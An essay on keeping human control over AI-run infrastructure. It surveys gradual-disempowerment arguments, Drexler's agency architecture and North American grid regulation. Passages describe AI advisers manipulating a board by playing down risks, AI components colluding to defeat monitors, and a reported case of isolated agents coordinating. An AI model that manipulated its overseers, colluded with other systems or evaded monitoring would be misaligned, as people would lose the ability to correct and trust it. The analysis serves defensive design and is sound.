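# Institutional options for keeping human control over automated infrastructure

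## The argument that human control is lost gradually

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, describes "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture until humans lose influence over all three without any takeover. This slower route requires neither of the two events that writers on the dangers of AI have mostly worried about. In one, someone deliberately uses an AI system to do enormous harm, such as by designing a biological weapon. In the other, a system with goals its makers never intended behaves well for a time, then suddenly moves to secure power.

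Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about whole societies, including automated infrastructure, meaning the electricity, water, transport, communications and industrial supply systems that machines mostly run from day to day. Infrastructure is a useful case because the handover there has an obvious dividing line. Machines can take operational control (the moment-to-moment and day-to-day decisions that keep a system going) while people keep strategic oversight (setting its goals, limits, investments and rules, with the power to reverse them). If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this division will not last, even though many people would find it acceptable or even attractive.

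They arrange their case by domain. Restated as a chain, it has four steps:

1. AI systems replace people in running the economy, the state and culture, because they do the work better or more cheaply.
2. Those social systems served people partly because they needed people, and this reason disappears along with the need.
3. Votes, ownership and law weaken too, since their force also depended on people being needed.
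4. Losses in the economy, the state and culture feed one another until nobody can reverse them.

### How each step works

Step 1 is a claim about competition. *Position* predicts in its lay summary that there will be more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost every social function, including decision-making, art and companionship as well as ordinary labour. This can happen even if nobody wants it. A manager who keeps people in a process that a rival has automated has higher costs or works more slowly, and eventually either automates too or is replaced by someone who will. To rebut the claim, one would have to show that this pressure is weak or that something holds it back; showing that most managers dislike the trend is not enough.

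In a hypothetical case, a company runs a regional electricity grid, and its engineers forecast demand and decide which power stations run each hour. An AI system forecasts better, so the company gives it the hourly schedule. The company then hands over maintenance, then fuel purchases, then the first draft of the ten-year investment plan. At every stage, someone can point to fewer outages or a lower bill. Grid companies are often monopolies, so this one faces competition indirectly, through a regulator who compares its costs with those of neighbouring companies and through large customers who can build elsewhere.

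Step 2 rests on a concept that does most of the work in the argument. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, consent or custom. No one has to legislate for it, and it operates differently in each domain:

- In the economy, firms need workers and therefore pay wages. Workers spend the wages, so it pays other firms to make things that people want.
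- In the state, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can withhold cooperation. A government that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has much less reason to give its citizens a say.
- In culture, habits and beliefs that left people unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out along with the groups that held them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought and on the whole a critic of the paper, singles this point out for praise in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Once human labour is obsolete, he notes, that constraint on cultural change no longer applies.

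Kulveit and colleagues accept that new technology has usually left people better off, which is the most natural reason for optimism, and they use the concept to explain why. They argue that the gains reached ordinary people because thriving economies and states needed them, so the record covers only a period when that need existed. They add that AI may worsen existing institutional failures, since a firm or ministry that pursues a slightly wrong target will pursue it far more effectively with AI.

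Engineers at the grid company used to be able to refuse an unsafe order, households provided most of the revenue, and towns had to agree to new power lines. If data centres and automated factories now provide most of the revenue and the engineers are gone, the company's cheapest schedule in a shortage may cut off households first, even if no one there wishes them harm, unless a rule forbids it.

The argument depends heavily on the word "partly" in step 2. Officials and managers also treat people decently out of conviction, habit and fear of the courts. For the argument to hold, these motives must either be too weak to sustain decent treatment on their own or depend in the end on people's usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues offer a causal mechanism for this, but they rely on history to show how large the effect is, and the history can be interpreted in more than one way.

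At step 3, elections still take place, shareholders still meet and statutes remain in force. Kulveit and colleagues class voting and consumer choice as explicit controls, and they expect both explicit and implicit controls to weaken. Consumers influence production only in proportion to what they spend. Legislators who rely on AI systems to propose bills, draft them and explain existing law keep the final vote, but they choose among options that they did not frame and may not understand. Property is worth having only while a state enforces the rights to it. That dependence matters because people who can still earn wages recover from losing their savings, but people who live wholly on a pension or a dividend may not.

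Kulveit has since offered the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as an illustration. It descends from offices that collected customs for the Crown from about the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a good deal of say over these taxes and could spend the proceeds. The present king has practically no say, though officials still collect the money in his name. Citizens could end up as the nominal owners of an automated economy in much the same way.

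At step 3, the grid company's regulator might still hold hearings on the investment plan, but an AI system would have written the plan using a model that no one on the regulator's staff can check. The licence would require a human signature, but signing would take only four minutes. Voters could remove the energy minister, but the successor would inherit the same company, model and lack of engineers.

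In step 4, the separate problems reinforce one another and become hard to escape. People who saw their economic position slipping would normally turn to the state or to public opinion for help. According to the lay summary, the companies that gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence both, and the resulting policies and attitudes will make them wealthier still. AI may also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for citizens to organise. In the grid example, the regional government has come to depend on taxes from the data centres, colleges have stopped training grid engineers, and the public has grown used to cheap power. The company has let its fallback lapse (a tested way to keep an essential service going, by hand or with simpler machines, after an AI system is switched off). Restoring human control would now mean losing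 money, reliability and political support all at once, and no single office could bear all three losses.

Davidson reasonably questioned this step. The economy, the state and culture start out in fairly good shape, and the links between them might keep them that way. For example, a rich electorate can elect a government that protects its wealth and pay for media that defend the arrangement. One of Kulveit's co-authors agreed that the domains are tightly coupled, but replied that the coupling can either stabilize them or worsen a decline. That seems right, and it means that step 4 can only amplify a decline that steps 1 to 3 have already begun.

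Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that ends in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the systems society depends on. They count this as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. They also think extinction is plausible, because keeping people alive and flourishing takes resources that a system with no need of people might use for something else. They offer some proposals for slowing the process but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

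### Industrial dehumanization and the erosion of control

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had reached a bleaker version of this view in 2024, focused on industry. For example, automated mines could supply automated factories, which build equipment for automated power stations, which power the mines. Once such a group of industries can sustain itself, it no longer needs people as producers or customers. Critch calls this process industrial dehumanization, in which a "machine economy" flourishes while the "human economy" languishes. In his account, people then die from side effects such as pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict.

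He also estimated an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, would arrive before the end of 2029.

- He gave a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. Four fifths of this, or 28 percentage points, falls before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040.
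- He gave a further 50% chance that humanity keeps control at first and then gradually cedes the Earth to AGI, again ending in extinction. Four fifths of this, or 40 points, falls between 2030 and 2040, and the last people die between 2040 and 2050.

The two chances add up to 85% because Critch defines them so that they do not overlap. If an early loss of control leads to extinction by way of automated industry, he counts it under the 35%. An early version of his text gave 44 points instead of 40 because of an arithmetic error, which did not affect the headline figures. Humanity gets past the early danger in 65% of cases, but 50 of those 65 points still end in extinction, so Critch in effect put the chance of a fatal gradual handover at about 77% for a world that had survived the arrival of AGI. He bases his arrival date for AGI on years of AI research and long private practice in forecasting.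 He gives reasons for the extinction figures but no calculation that others could rerun, so they are best read as a measure of how alarmed one informed person is.

Critch differs on the cause. He thinks AGI would unlock extreme economic competition, but he expects the process to reach extinction because some people will accept it. He calls their attitude successionism, by which he means accepting machines as a species that will succeed humanity, while foreseeing and tolerating human extinction. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to go along with dehumanization and to gain power by doing so, until machines replace them too. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he believed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt this way. One person's impression of one profession is weak evidence for a claim about who will steer the world economy. Still, his argument is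 a problem for those who hope that obedient AI will be enough, since an obedient system also obeys successionists.

One reader asked Critch why automated industry would be what kills people, since any technology that could run a whole economy could presumably kill them faster in other ways. Critch largely agreed about extinction within ten years. He uses the slower process of industrial automation to explain later deaths, up to 2050, though the outcome might become inevitable well before then. To prevent this, he proposes maintaining industries that serve people and have no use for machines as customers, especially healthcare.

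In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from national security and write mostly about deterrence between rival states and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A short passage covers the "erosion of control", which is one of three ways they think people could lose control of AI. The other two are a person deliberately releasing a dangerous system and AI research automating itself and outrunning its safeguards.

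In the scenario Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, go on to run projects and departments, and end up managing supply chains too complex for any person to follow. Each gain in speed forces everyone else to use more AI to keep up, which they call self-reinforcing dependence. It leads to what they call irreversible entanglement, where no one can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. They compare this to the power grid, which a society could in principle switch off but in practice can't because the harm would be immense. People meanwhile lose the skills they would need to take back control. Armed forces follow the same path, since a force without AI would be outmatched by one that has it.

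This account fits infrastructure most directly of the three and makes the fewest assumptions. It does not need step 2. Even if an automated grid kept serving households well and every institution remained as benevolent as before, people would still be unable to turn the system off or run it themselves. Their strategic oversight would no longer include the power to reverse a decision.

| Account | Cause | Speed | End state |
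|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition replaces people, and institutions lose a reason to serve them | Incremental, with no dates | Permanent loss of human influence, possibly extinction |
| Critch | Industries come to sustain themselves without people, and a minority accepts the result | Mostly set in motion from 2030 to 2040, complete by 2050 | Extinction |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Firms and armies need AI to keep pace and then cannot remove it | Many small decisions, though automation may hit whole sectors at once | People at the margin of an economy that AI systems control in effect |

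The word "gradual" can mislead, because the process is gradual only in comparison with a sudden coup by machines. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likens it to "slow takeoff", an older term for AI progress that is slow only compared with scenarios in which everything changes almost overnight. Critch's dates leave a couple of decades at most, which is a short time for a legislature and less than the working life of many power stations.

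### Would aligned AI prevent it?

An AI system is aligned when it does what the people responsible for it intend. Several critics think the argument for gradual disempowerment is much weaker if each person can have a capable system that faithfully serves them. People would ask their systems what a proposed arrangement was likely to lead to, and would choose something else if it would strip them of power. They could also have AI representatives look after their interests inside companies and governments, at machine speed. Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He grants that people could lose power without any AI system seeking it, but finds this much less worrying than cases where an AI system does seek power.

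Defenders of the argument have given several replies, of uneven strength. Kulveit replies that companies and states build and run most AI, and he expects them to align it with their own interests, which match those of their members or citizens less well than people suppose. He imagines someone asking a well-behaved assistant whether society is on a path to disempowerment. The assistant confirms that it is and says the remedy is a drastic reform of government, but declines to help because its overseers answer to that government. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with the grid company. A household's AI adviser could explain accurately that the household will lose power first in the next shortage, but it has no control over the schedule.

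Another reply is that AI abilities may be uneven. Developers build what customers pay for, so they may produce systems that excel at engineering and sales but remain poor at foreseeing slow institutional drift, a skill for which there is almost no good training data. This is possible, but the argument also depends on AI being good enough to replace people almost everywhere, including in government. The more completely AI can replace people, the stranger it would be for it to lack this one ability.

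The strongest reply seems to be that making a system trustworthy, and then proving that it is, may take time and reduce performance. A company that is falling behind its competitors could knowingly accept a successor system with a 90% chance of being aligned if that system would let the company survive. Safe methods would then exist but go unused. Davidson would call this a case of misalignment, and strictly speaking he is right, but competition would have put the misaligned system in charge.

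Some of the dispute is over the meaning of "aligned". Kulveit has said that the convincing versions of the argument do not require misalignment if an aligned system is roughly one that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts among those wants tolerably well. He agrees that they do require misalignment if an aligned system must carry out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. Davidson holds that even the weaker kind of alignment would remove most of his worry. The real disagreement is therefore whether people would still direct society if each system faithfully served its developer and clients. A participant in the debate also argued that people's economic usefulness has given them a margin of safety, which supports the paper under either definition. Even dreadful governments have mostly stopped short of starving or killing a large share of their citizens,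 whose labour they needed. Without that need, a degree of misalignment that people could once have survived might be fatal.

### Could owners and voters reverse it?

One critic argued that some humans will end up holding most of the power even without large-scale coordination, because people can see what is happening and want to keep what they have. Shareholders want to go on owning companies, board members want to go on running them, and politicians want to stay in office, so each will resist an arrangement that removes them. On this view, letting AI systems make the decisions is harmless as long as people decide who gets to spend the profits.

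A defender of the argument answered with a simple model. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and AI systems, and each decides every week whether its people stay in charge. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, provided its people remain in charge. The team with more power at the end of the week survives. The defender predicts that A will win and that its people will have lost control.

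The logic is sound as far as it goes, because adding a condition to a maximisation problem can never raise the maximum. If *X* is the set of available strategies, *C* the subset that keeps people in charge, and *P* the power a strategy yields, then the best *P* within *C* is at most equal to the best *P* within *X*. Team B can therefore tie but never win. But the critic disputes two of the model's assumptions, that the gap between the two maxima is large enough to matter and that the stronger team eliminates the weaker one. The critic asked why both teams could not survive. That objection is reasonable for a grid company with a legal monopoly, but perhaps weaker for two armies.

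Coordination could remove the pressure, but the paper's defenders expect it to fail even among the powerful. Rivals who agree to slow down must still decide how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct. Some will prefer a century of wealth, after which AI inherits control, to a smaller share now. Each party that makes this trade makes it harder for the others to refuse it.

Both sides cite the history of kings and aristocrats. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, points to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. A critic of the comparison with monarchs replied that Europe's kings did not lose power gradually. Parliament's supporters fought and beheaded Charles I, James II was driven from the throne,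 and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British kings gave way peacefully with those precedents in mind. On that reading, the proper analogy is a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by surrender in the rest, which is close to the sudden scenario that Kulveit and colleagues set out to replace.

The objection succeeds against the example of the kings, which shows that a title can outlast the power behind it but gives little support to the idea that power is transferred quietly. Duvenaud's landowners are a better precedent because their relative position declined without anyone having to take their estates. Many of them still lived very comfortably, however, and the analogy cannot show how far people can fall behind in relative terms before they are in absolute danger.

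### Who ends up in control?

If people lose power, someone or something else presumably gains it. A commenter on the forum version of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* accepted that society's alignment with human interests depends on human labour and thought. But the commenter expected the dynamics the paper describes to give power to a small group of people, or to AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary way, and thought it less likely that everybody would be completely disempowered. Davidson holds a similar view.

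Kulveit answers that governments face a dilemma. Officials could align the state's AI systems to the state in general, but then the systems would govern, the officials would approve whatever reached them, and no human would have much real power. Or they could align the systems to a particular person, such as a president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship. He expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. He thinks the first outcome is more natural than it sounds because he doubts that leaders direct their institutions even now. In his view, a prime minister or chief executive gets status and a share of power in return for serving the organisation's own logic, mostly without noticing the bargain.

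Davidson objected that officeholders would have every chance to see the change coming and adjust the systems' goals. And if engineers really did align an AI system to the state's formal purposes, it would protect the population, since those purposes normally include doing so. Kulveit's dilemma also leaves out intermediate arrangements, in which systems answer to several offices that check one another, much as civil servants do today. Kulveit would presumably reply that such checks worked because the offices were staffed by people who could refuse an order, which brings the dispute back to step 2.

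The difference between these outcomes may be slight for a household served by the grid company, since it has lost its say in each of them, but it is large for anyone designing an institution. If a few people end up with control, courts, auditors and voters can identify and restrain them. If Kulveit is right that no particular person or group ends up with it, removing the person at the top changes very little, and the power to overrule the machines has to lie with people who still know how to run the system without them.

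## Arranging AI systems like an organisation with people choosing the plans

People can overrule a machine only if the important decisions reach them while there is still time to choose. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes a way of arranging AI systems that would routinely bring those decisions to people. Drexler was responding to an older worry than gradual disempowerment, that a single superintelligent agent might make its own plans and carry them out against human wishes. He argued that nobody needs to build such an agent, because a collection of specialised systems could provide all the services people want, such as translating a book, testing a drug or designing a sound bridge, and could also develop new ones.

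An agency architecture divides planning, choosing, doing and checking among separate AI systems and people, as organisations do. The 2019 report covers the parts of this arrangement in separate chapters. Drexler later combined them in a short paper on what he called "open agencies", and by January 2025, in the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he was using the term "agency architecture". He considers the idea so intuitive that it shouldn't need a name. His essay *How to Harness Powerful AI* discusses it at greater length.

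A large part of the case for this arrangement is that it is familiar. Organisations have always had to get dependable work from people whose private aims nobody can inspect. Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of his essays that he produced by steering and editing summaries from the AI model Claude, that they do this through authority, delegation, accountability and review. A company doesn't need to know its treasurer's motives if a second person signs the payments and a third audits the books. Drexler thinks AI systems suit this treatment better than employees do, because they can be more stable, more transparent and easier to steer than people with careers and ambitions.

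### A ten-year grid expansion

Suppose the regional grid company has to raise its capacity by a third over ten years. Its board, the regulator and the regional government first write a brief that states the target, a spending limit and a few conditions, including that households lose power last in a shortage. The work then goes through six stages.

1. Several AI systems from different suppliers draft plans. One proposes long-distance lines, another batteries beside the towns, and a third payments to factories that cut their demand at peak hours. These systems decide nothing, and the company will throw most of the drafts away.
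2. Other systems look for faults. They simulate a week of winter storms, recalculate the costs and work out which towns bear the most risk. A critic can send a draft back but can't approve one.
3. The board chooses among the three or four plans that survive, with AI advisers that compete to identify problems and explain the trade-offs. The regulator then accepts or refuses the effect on bills. People decide here which plan to follow, how much to spend and which later decisions must come back to them.
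4. Specialised systems carry out the plan as several hundred separate tasks. One of them might manage the building of a single substation, with 18 months, £40 million and authority to order equipment but not to move the site. It decides everything within those limits, and its job ends when the substation works.
5. Separate monitoring systems compare spending, progress and safety with the plan. They report to the board, its auditors and the regulator, and have no power to give orders to the systems doing the building.
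6. In the fourth year, a data centre that had reserved a fifth of the new capacity cancels. The monitors report this, the drafting systems produce alternatives, and the board chooses again.

In this example, machines have almost all the operational control, while people keep strategic oversight by making the few decisions that set direction. The last stage is also relevant to a standard problem in AI safety, how to make a system with a fixed goal accept correction. Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that sensible plans always include plans for revising them, so correction is part of the job from the start.

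The stages are separate roles, but the systems that fill them need not have different abilities. Drexler says that large and arbitrarily capable models could in principle fill any or all of the roles. He thinks the scheme suits projects that need many skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. A single agent may be both efficient and unproblematic for driving a car.

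### Tactical and strategic decisions

Drexler expects machines to take over a great many decisions. Speed counts in the decisions he calls tactical, such as guiding a missile or high-frequency share trading, and anyone who insists on having a human make them may lose to someone who doesn't. Strategic decisions guide action over a long period, carry higher stakes and often depend on criteria that people can't state exactly. Quality matters more than speed in these decisions, and he argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand them over to machines. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, and a person can choose among them with little disadvantage.

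A strategy chosen slowly can still be carried out quickly. The United States has planned and revised its nuclear strategy over decades, yet the strategy provides for a swift counterstrike. The grid company can also decide in advance which customers to disconnect, and in what order, if a large power station fails. Automatic equipment carries out that decision in a fraction of a second. If something unforeseen happens, Drexler adds, an executive could look over a list of good options and quickly choose one by instinct.

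Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow basic AI research, meaning work on things like algorithms and training methods. He distinguishes three kinds of involvement. Participation means acting inside a process, which can delay it. Guidance means setting its objectives and assessing its results, and monitoring means watching it closely enough to step in. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the process, so neither need hold it up. He expressly leaves aside applications in the world, so this argument doesn't cover infrastructure such as a power line. For engineering design, he argues instead that finding out what people want is part of the work, so oversight adds value to the result.

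That might be enough when the board's decisions take up only a small share of a programme's time. If the board takes six weeks over each of five major choices, it uses 30 of the 520 weeks in a ten-year programme, or about 6%, and construction can continue during some of those weeks. If AI systems shorten the whole programme to two years, the same 30 weeks make up about 29% of it. As AI systems speed up the rest of the work, human decisions account for more of the total time, and a company with rivals could gain more by dropping them.

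Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategic one without anyone intending it. Servicing one transformer this month and leaving another until spring is a tactical choice, but after six years, several thousand such choices have determined which substations are worn out, and therefore which expansion plans the company can still afford. Monitors could report these combined effects, but only if someone had foreseen which small decisions would matter together.

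### Keeping tasks bounded

A bounded task has limits on its scope, duration and resources. Drexler relies on these limits to avoid a danger other writers had identified. For a wide range of goals, an AI system would do better if it stayed switched on, kept its goal unchanged and gained more intelligence and resources, so a capable system might pursue all of these whatever its makers wanted. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told Drexler around 1990 that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery.

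Drexler replies that this reasoning applies to goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that translates a sentence has no goal beyond translating it, however much intelligence its makers apply to the job. Acquiring resources or planning for its own survival would be wasted effort, and developers who train for efficiency would tend to remove such habits. The system building the substation should likewise try to use less time and money.

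This is persuasive for the substation, but a grid company also has duties that never end, such as keeping the region's power reliable. It can divide that duty into yearly assignments, but each year's system could then meet its target by wearing out the equipment, unless the company also scores it on the condition it leaves the grid in. Once the score covers later years, the system's goal becomes partly open-ended again. The company would have to set the time horizon deliberately, since a longer one would protect the equipment but bound the system less tightly.

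Drexler accepts that some tasks may be unbounded. One of his examples is a system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in prices and then cause the fall by crashing a power grid. He thinks people would have to choose to build such a system, since useful work doesn't require it.

He also concedes a point that matters more for gradual disempowerment than for the danger he had in mind. Even if every system has a bounded task, he expects society as a whole to move towards protecting AI systems, improving them and giving them resources, because useful systems attract investment and useless ones are scrapped. He calls these tendencies tropisms, a word biologists use for a plant's growth towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. He seems right about that, but the argument for gradual loss of control depends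 only on a drift, which thousands of systems could produce even if each completed its bounded task correctly.

### Advisers that steer the choice

The board can't assess a ten-year plan without help, so it relies on AI advisers at the one stage where people are in charge. Drexler argues that whether those advisers manipulate the board depends on what their developers train them to maximise.

Let *V* be the value of the outcome if the board accepts an AI adviser's plan, *V₀* the value if it refuses, and *p* the probability that it accepts. An adviser trained to produce good outcomes has an expected score of *pV* + (1 − *p*)*V₀*. When its plan is better than the alternative, it can raise that score by improving the plan or by making acceptance more likely, which may be easier. Suppose *V* is 100, *V₀* is 60 and *p* is one half, so the expected score is 80. If the adviser raises *p* to 0.9 by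 playing down the risks, the score rises to 96. With *p* still at one half, it would need a plan worth 132 to reach the same score.

Drexler's remedy is to score the adviser only on *V*, the value of the outcome if the board accepts. The score then no longer depends on *p*, so the adviser gains nothing from manipulation. He would also have advisers present several options with different costs, benefits and risks, leaving out any that another option matches or beats on every count. People would weigh the remaining options themselves, because their preferences rarely fit a single scale.

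The logic is correct, but someone has to measure *V*. The grid company learns the true value only of the plan it builds, and only years later. Developers who want to train an adviser this year need a score sooner. They could use simulations, which are only as good as the underlying model of the grid. They could also ask board members how useful they found the advice, which is much easier but restores the incentive to please. Drexler accepts that the market may create the same incentive. If developers compete on demand for their systems, he writes, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive, and without some counter-pressure, competition will often favour systems that manipulate people.

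Rival advisers help because each has a reason to expose the others' exaggerations, but they help less with omissions. If all the drafting systems have learned from past grid plans that company boards dislike paying factories to cut demand, the board may never see that option, even though no one has lied about it. To guard against this, the regulator or a group of residents could commission their own drafts. Even then, the arrangement depends on board members being able to tell a sound objection from one that is merely well worded, and no change to how advisers are scored will remove the limits of people reviewing machine output.

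### Collusion among the parts

Separating roles would achieve nothing if the drafting systems, critics and monitors all colluded against the board. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile, though many writers on AI risk have assumed it is inevitable among highly capable systems. He lists paired conditions that make it easier or harder. His 2019 list had five pairs, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adds a sixth, on communication. The table's third column applies all six to the grid company.

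| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Measure for the grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Obtain drafts and criticism from several suppliers |
| A scheme works even if some refuse to join | A scheme fails unless all join | Let any single critic stop a plan and call in people |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposed aims | Train critics separately and reward them for finding faults |
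| Free communication | A few narrow channels | Pass every message through a channel that people can inspect |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, mostly out of sight | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier plans |
| Common knowledge of all these conditions | No such common knowledge | Tell each system only what its task requires |

Drexler points out that engineers would want most of what is in the second column anyway. Competing drafts produce better plans, independent critics catch mistakes, and components with few connections are easier to repair. He also addresses the worry that very intelligent systems could work out that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. He replies that such systems would also work out that some of the others are judges and competitors quite unlike themselves, and would conclude that deception was too risky.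 He has had the idea since at least around 1990, when Minsky urged him to publish it.

Several of these conditions are hard to meet on a real project. Fixed models without memory can evaluate a plan, but a system that monitors construction for ten years needs memory of what happened earlier. Suppliers may train their models on much the same text, or build them on the same underlying model, so a critic and a drafting system from different suppliers could still be closely related.

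The second condition also has a drawback. If each of 20 critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound plans, and their errors are independent, about 64% of sound plans will draw at least one objection and be stopped. Managers would soon ask that two or three critics agree before a plan is stopped, and collusion could then succeed even if one or two critics refused to take part.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another. Those agents ran on only two models, so the case does not refute the argument about diversity. But it is a strong reason for operators to test isolation rather than assume it, and not to expect safety just from having many agents.

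On a power grid, AI systems may be more likely to fail together because of a shared gap in their training data than because they collude. If every model was trained on weather records from the same mild decades, the drafting systems will underestimate a drought, the critics will miss the error, and the monitors will report no problem. Assigning opposed roles encourages critics to find faults, but it can't supply information missing from all their training data. Differences in training data would help with both problems, so that row of the table is probably the most valuable.

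### Free-running agents

Another objection is that companies will not want this arrangement. Companies may prefer what *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls free-running agents, systems that pursue open-ended objectives without returning to people for each decision. A single agent told to expand the grid profitably would not need a committee to pass drafts to critics or a board meeting in the fourth year.

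The technical version of this objection is a dilemma. It is hard to be sure that very capable components are safe, but a collection of components weak enough to be safe may not compete with a single capable agent. Drexler in effect accepts the first problem, since he allows very capable models in every role and relies on the checks between them to contain their faults. Safety then depends heavily on the drafting stage, because a system that can invent a plan no human engineer would have found can also include a step whose purpose no human engineer will see. Drexler would have people reject plans that are poorly explained. A reader's comment on *The Open Agency Model* objected that a written plan isn't enough, and called for interpretability work too, meaning methods for examining what happens inside a model.

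Drexler argues that merging planning, decision, construction and auditing into one opaque process would cost a lot and would not make things simpler. Owners separate these functions today because they want to know who spent the money and whether what was built works. In the 2019 report, he also predicts that self-interest will lead senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone removes them by force, since delegating increasingly high-level decisions brings growing risks and shrinking benefits.

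*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk) considers both this arrangement and the pressures to build agents, and plans for either outcome. This seems sensible, because the answer probably varies by industry. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* recommends resolving apparent conflicts between Drexler's views and others by narrowing the range of cases that one of them covers, which works fairly well here. A grid company builds things that last for decades, needs permits and has to explain its spending to a regulator, so separate roles add little burden. A trading firm or an online retailer makes fast decisions that it can easily undo, so it may see less reason to wait for a person to decide.

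Even where this arrangement works for those who use it, it doesn't solve the problem for everyone else. Drexler acknowledges that people could use such capable AI services to build dangerous agents, and he proposes putting strong defences in place first. In the open-agencies paper, he allows that this may take a level of human coordination that is hard to achieve.

### Who does the choosing

Drexler disputes part of the first step in the argument for gradual loss. He agrees that AI systems will replace people in drafting, building and much of the checking, but denies that competition will push people out of choosing between plans, at least where the stakes are high and a delay of a few weeks is acceptable. If he is right, a society could automate the running of its infrastructure almost completely and still set its direction. The revision stage also addresses the concern of Hendrycks and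 colleagues that people will become unable to reverse what they have handed over, though a right to change the plan is of little use if the company has not maintained its fallback.

He offers much less on step 2, the loss of the reason institutions had to serve people. The scheme needs only a few people to choose the plans, and it doesn't determine who they are. It would work as well for a board that answers only to shareholders, or for a military government, as for an elected council. It also replaces most of the engineers who could refuse an unsafe order. *Liberty by Design* points out that such employees could also alert the public to abuses. A monitor will report a breach of the rule that households lose power last, but not if the board has deleted that rule from the brief.

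The wording of the brief also matters because some goals are harder to measure than others. *Book Review* (2019), a discussion of the report on the blog Slate Star Codex, passes on the worry that AI services will naturally be better at objective targets, such as profit, than at vague ones, such as acting responsibly. That could strengthen the worst tendencies of companies without a matching gain for ordinary people. The grid company's systems can measure the cost of a unit of electricity precisely, but would struggle to measure whether a town got a fair hearing over a new power line. Drexler hopes that models trained to predict human approval will narrow this gap. They might, but someone would still have to decide whose approval the models should predict.

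Drexler doesn't claim that the architecture settles such questions. In his closing comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he writes that many AI risks "are not safety risks and have no technical solution." In the 2019 report's discussion of medical research, he lists regulatory agencies, citizens' groups and legislatures among the overseers, and notes that law and regulation already require much of that oversight. The same bodies could help oversee a power grid under this architecture, but a grid company has little reason to include them unless the law requires it.

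## Laws and regulators that require human control of infrastructure

A legislature can give a grid company a reason to keep outsiders involved in its decisions when the company has little reason of its own. The law can place duties on the organisations that run infrastructure and empower a public body to inspect them, give them orders and fine them. Legal duties counter the first step in the argument for gradual loss, because a duty that binds every company removes most of the competitive disadvantage of keeping human operators. They are a weaker answer to step 3, because they depend on the strength of the state that enforces them.

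### The North American grid

Electricity already has a system of this kind. On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in northern Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and failed within about 40 minutes of each other. The alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had stopped working earlier that afternoon, and its control room staff didn't realise how serious the situation was. The failures then spread across utilities and cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force of the two governments reported the following year that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout, but nobody gave the order to do so.

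Reliability standards for utilities were voluntary at the time. The industry had set up the body that wrote them, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), in 1968, after a major blackout in 1965. A utility that spent less on tree trimming kept the savings, but many of the people it put at risk were other companies' customers. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

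Under these standards, organisations called reliability coordinators have the highest operating authority. Each one watches the high-voltage grid across a wide region and can order the utilities there to change a power station's output, reroute power or disconnect customers. A utility must obey, whatever the expense, unless the order is physically impossible, unsafe, harmful to equipment or illegal, in which case it must tell the coordinator that it can't comply. Coordinators existed before 2003, but the one covering FirstEnergy had software trouble of its own that afternoon and no reliable picture of the failing lines, so its position in the hierarchy helped little.

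The standards also require coordinators and the main grid operators to fill their real-time control room posts with people who have passed a NERC examination and who keep their certificates current through continuing education, some of it in simulated emergencies. This maintains a pool of trained people even if some companies would not choose to pay for them. The requirement does not limit how much of the work software may do. Automatic controls already adjust generators every few seconds, and an operator who approved an AI system's schedule each hour without reading it would apparently still satisfy the staffing rule.

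Another standard comes close to requiring a fallback. Organisations that control the grid must be able to switch from a lost control centre to their backup arrangements within two hours, and must test this every year, running on the backup for at least two hours. Few AI rules are nearly as precise. But a backup centre may well run the same software as the main one, so the test is better evidence that an organisation could keep operating after a fire at its headquarters than after losing its AI systems.

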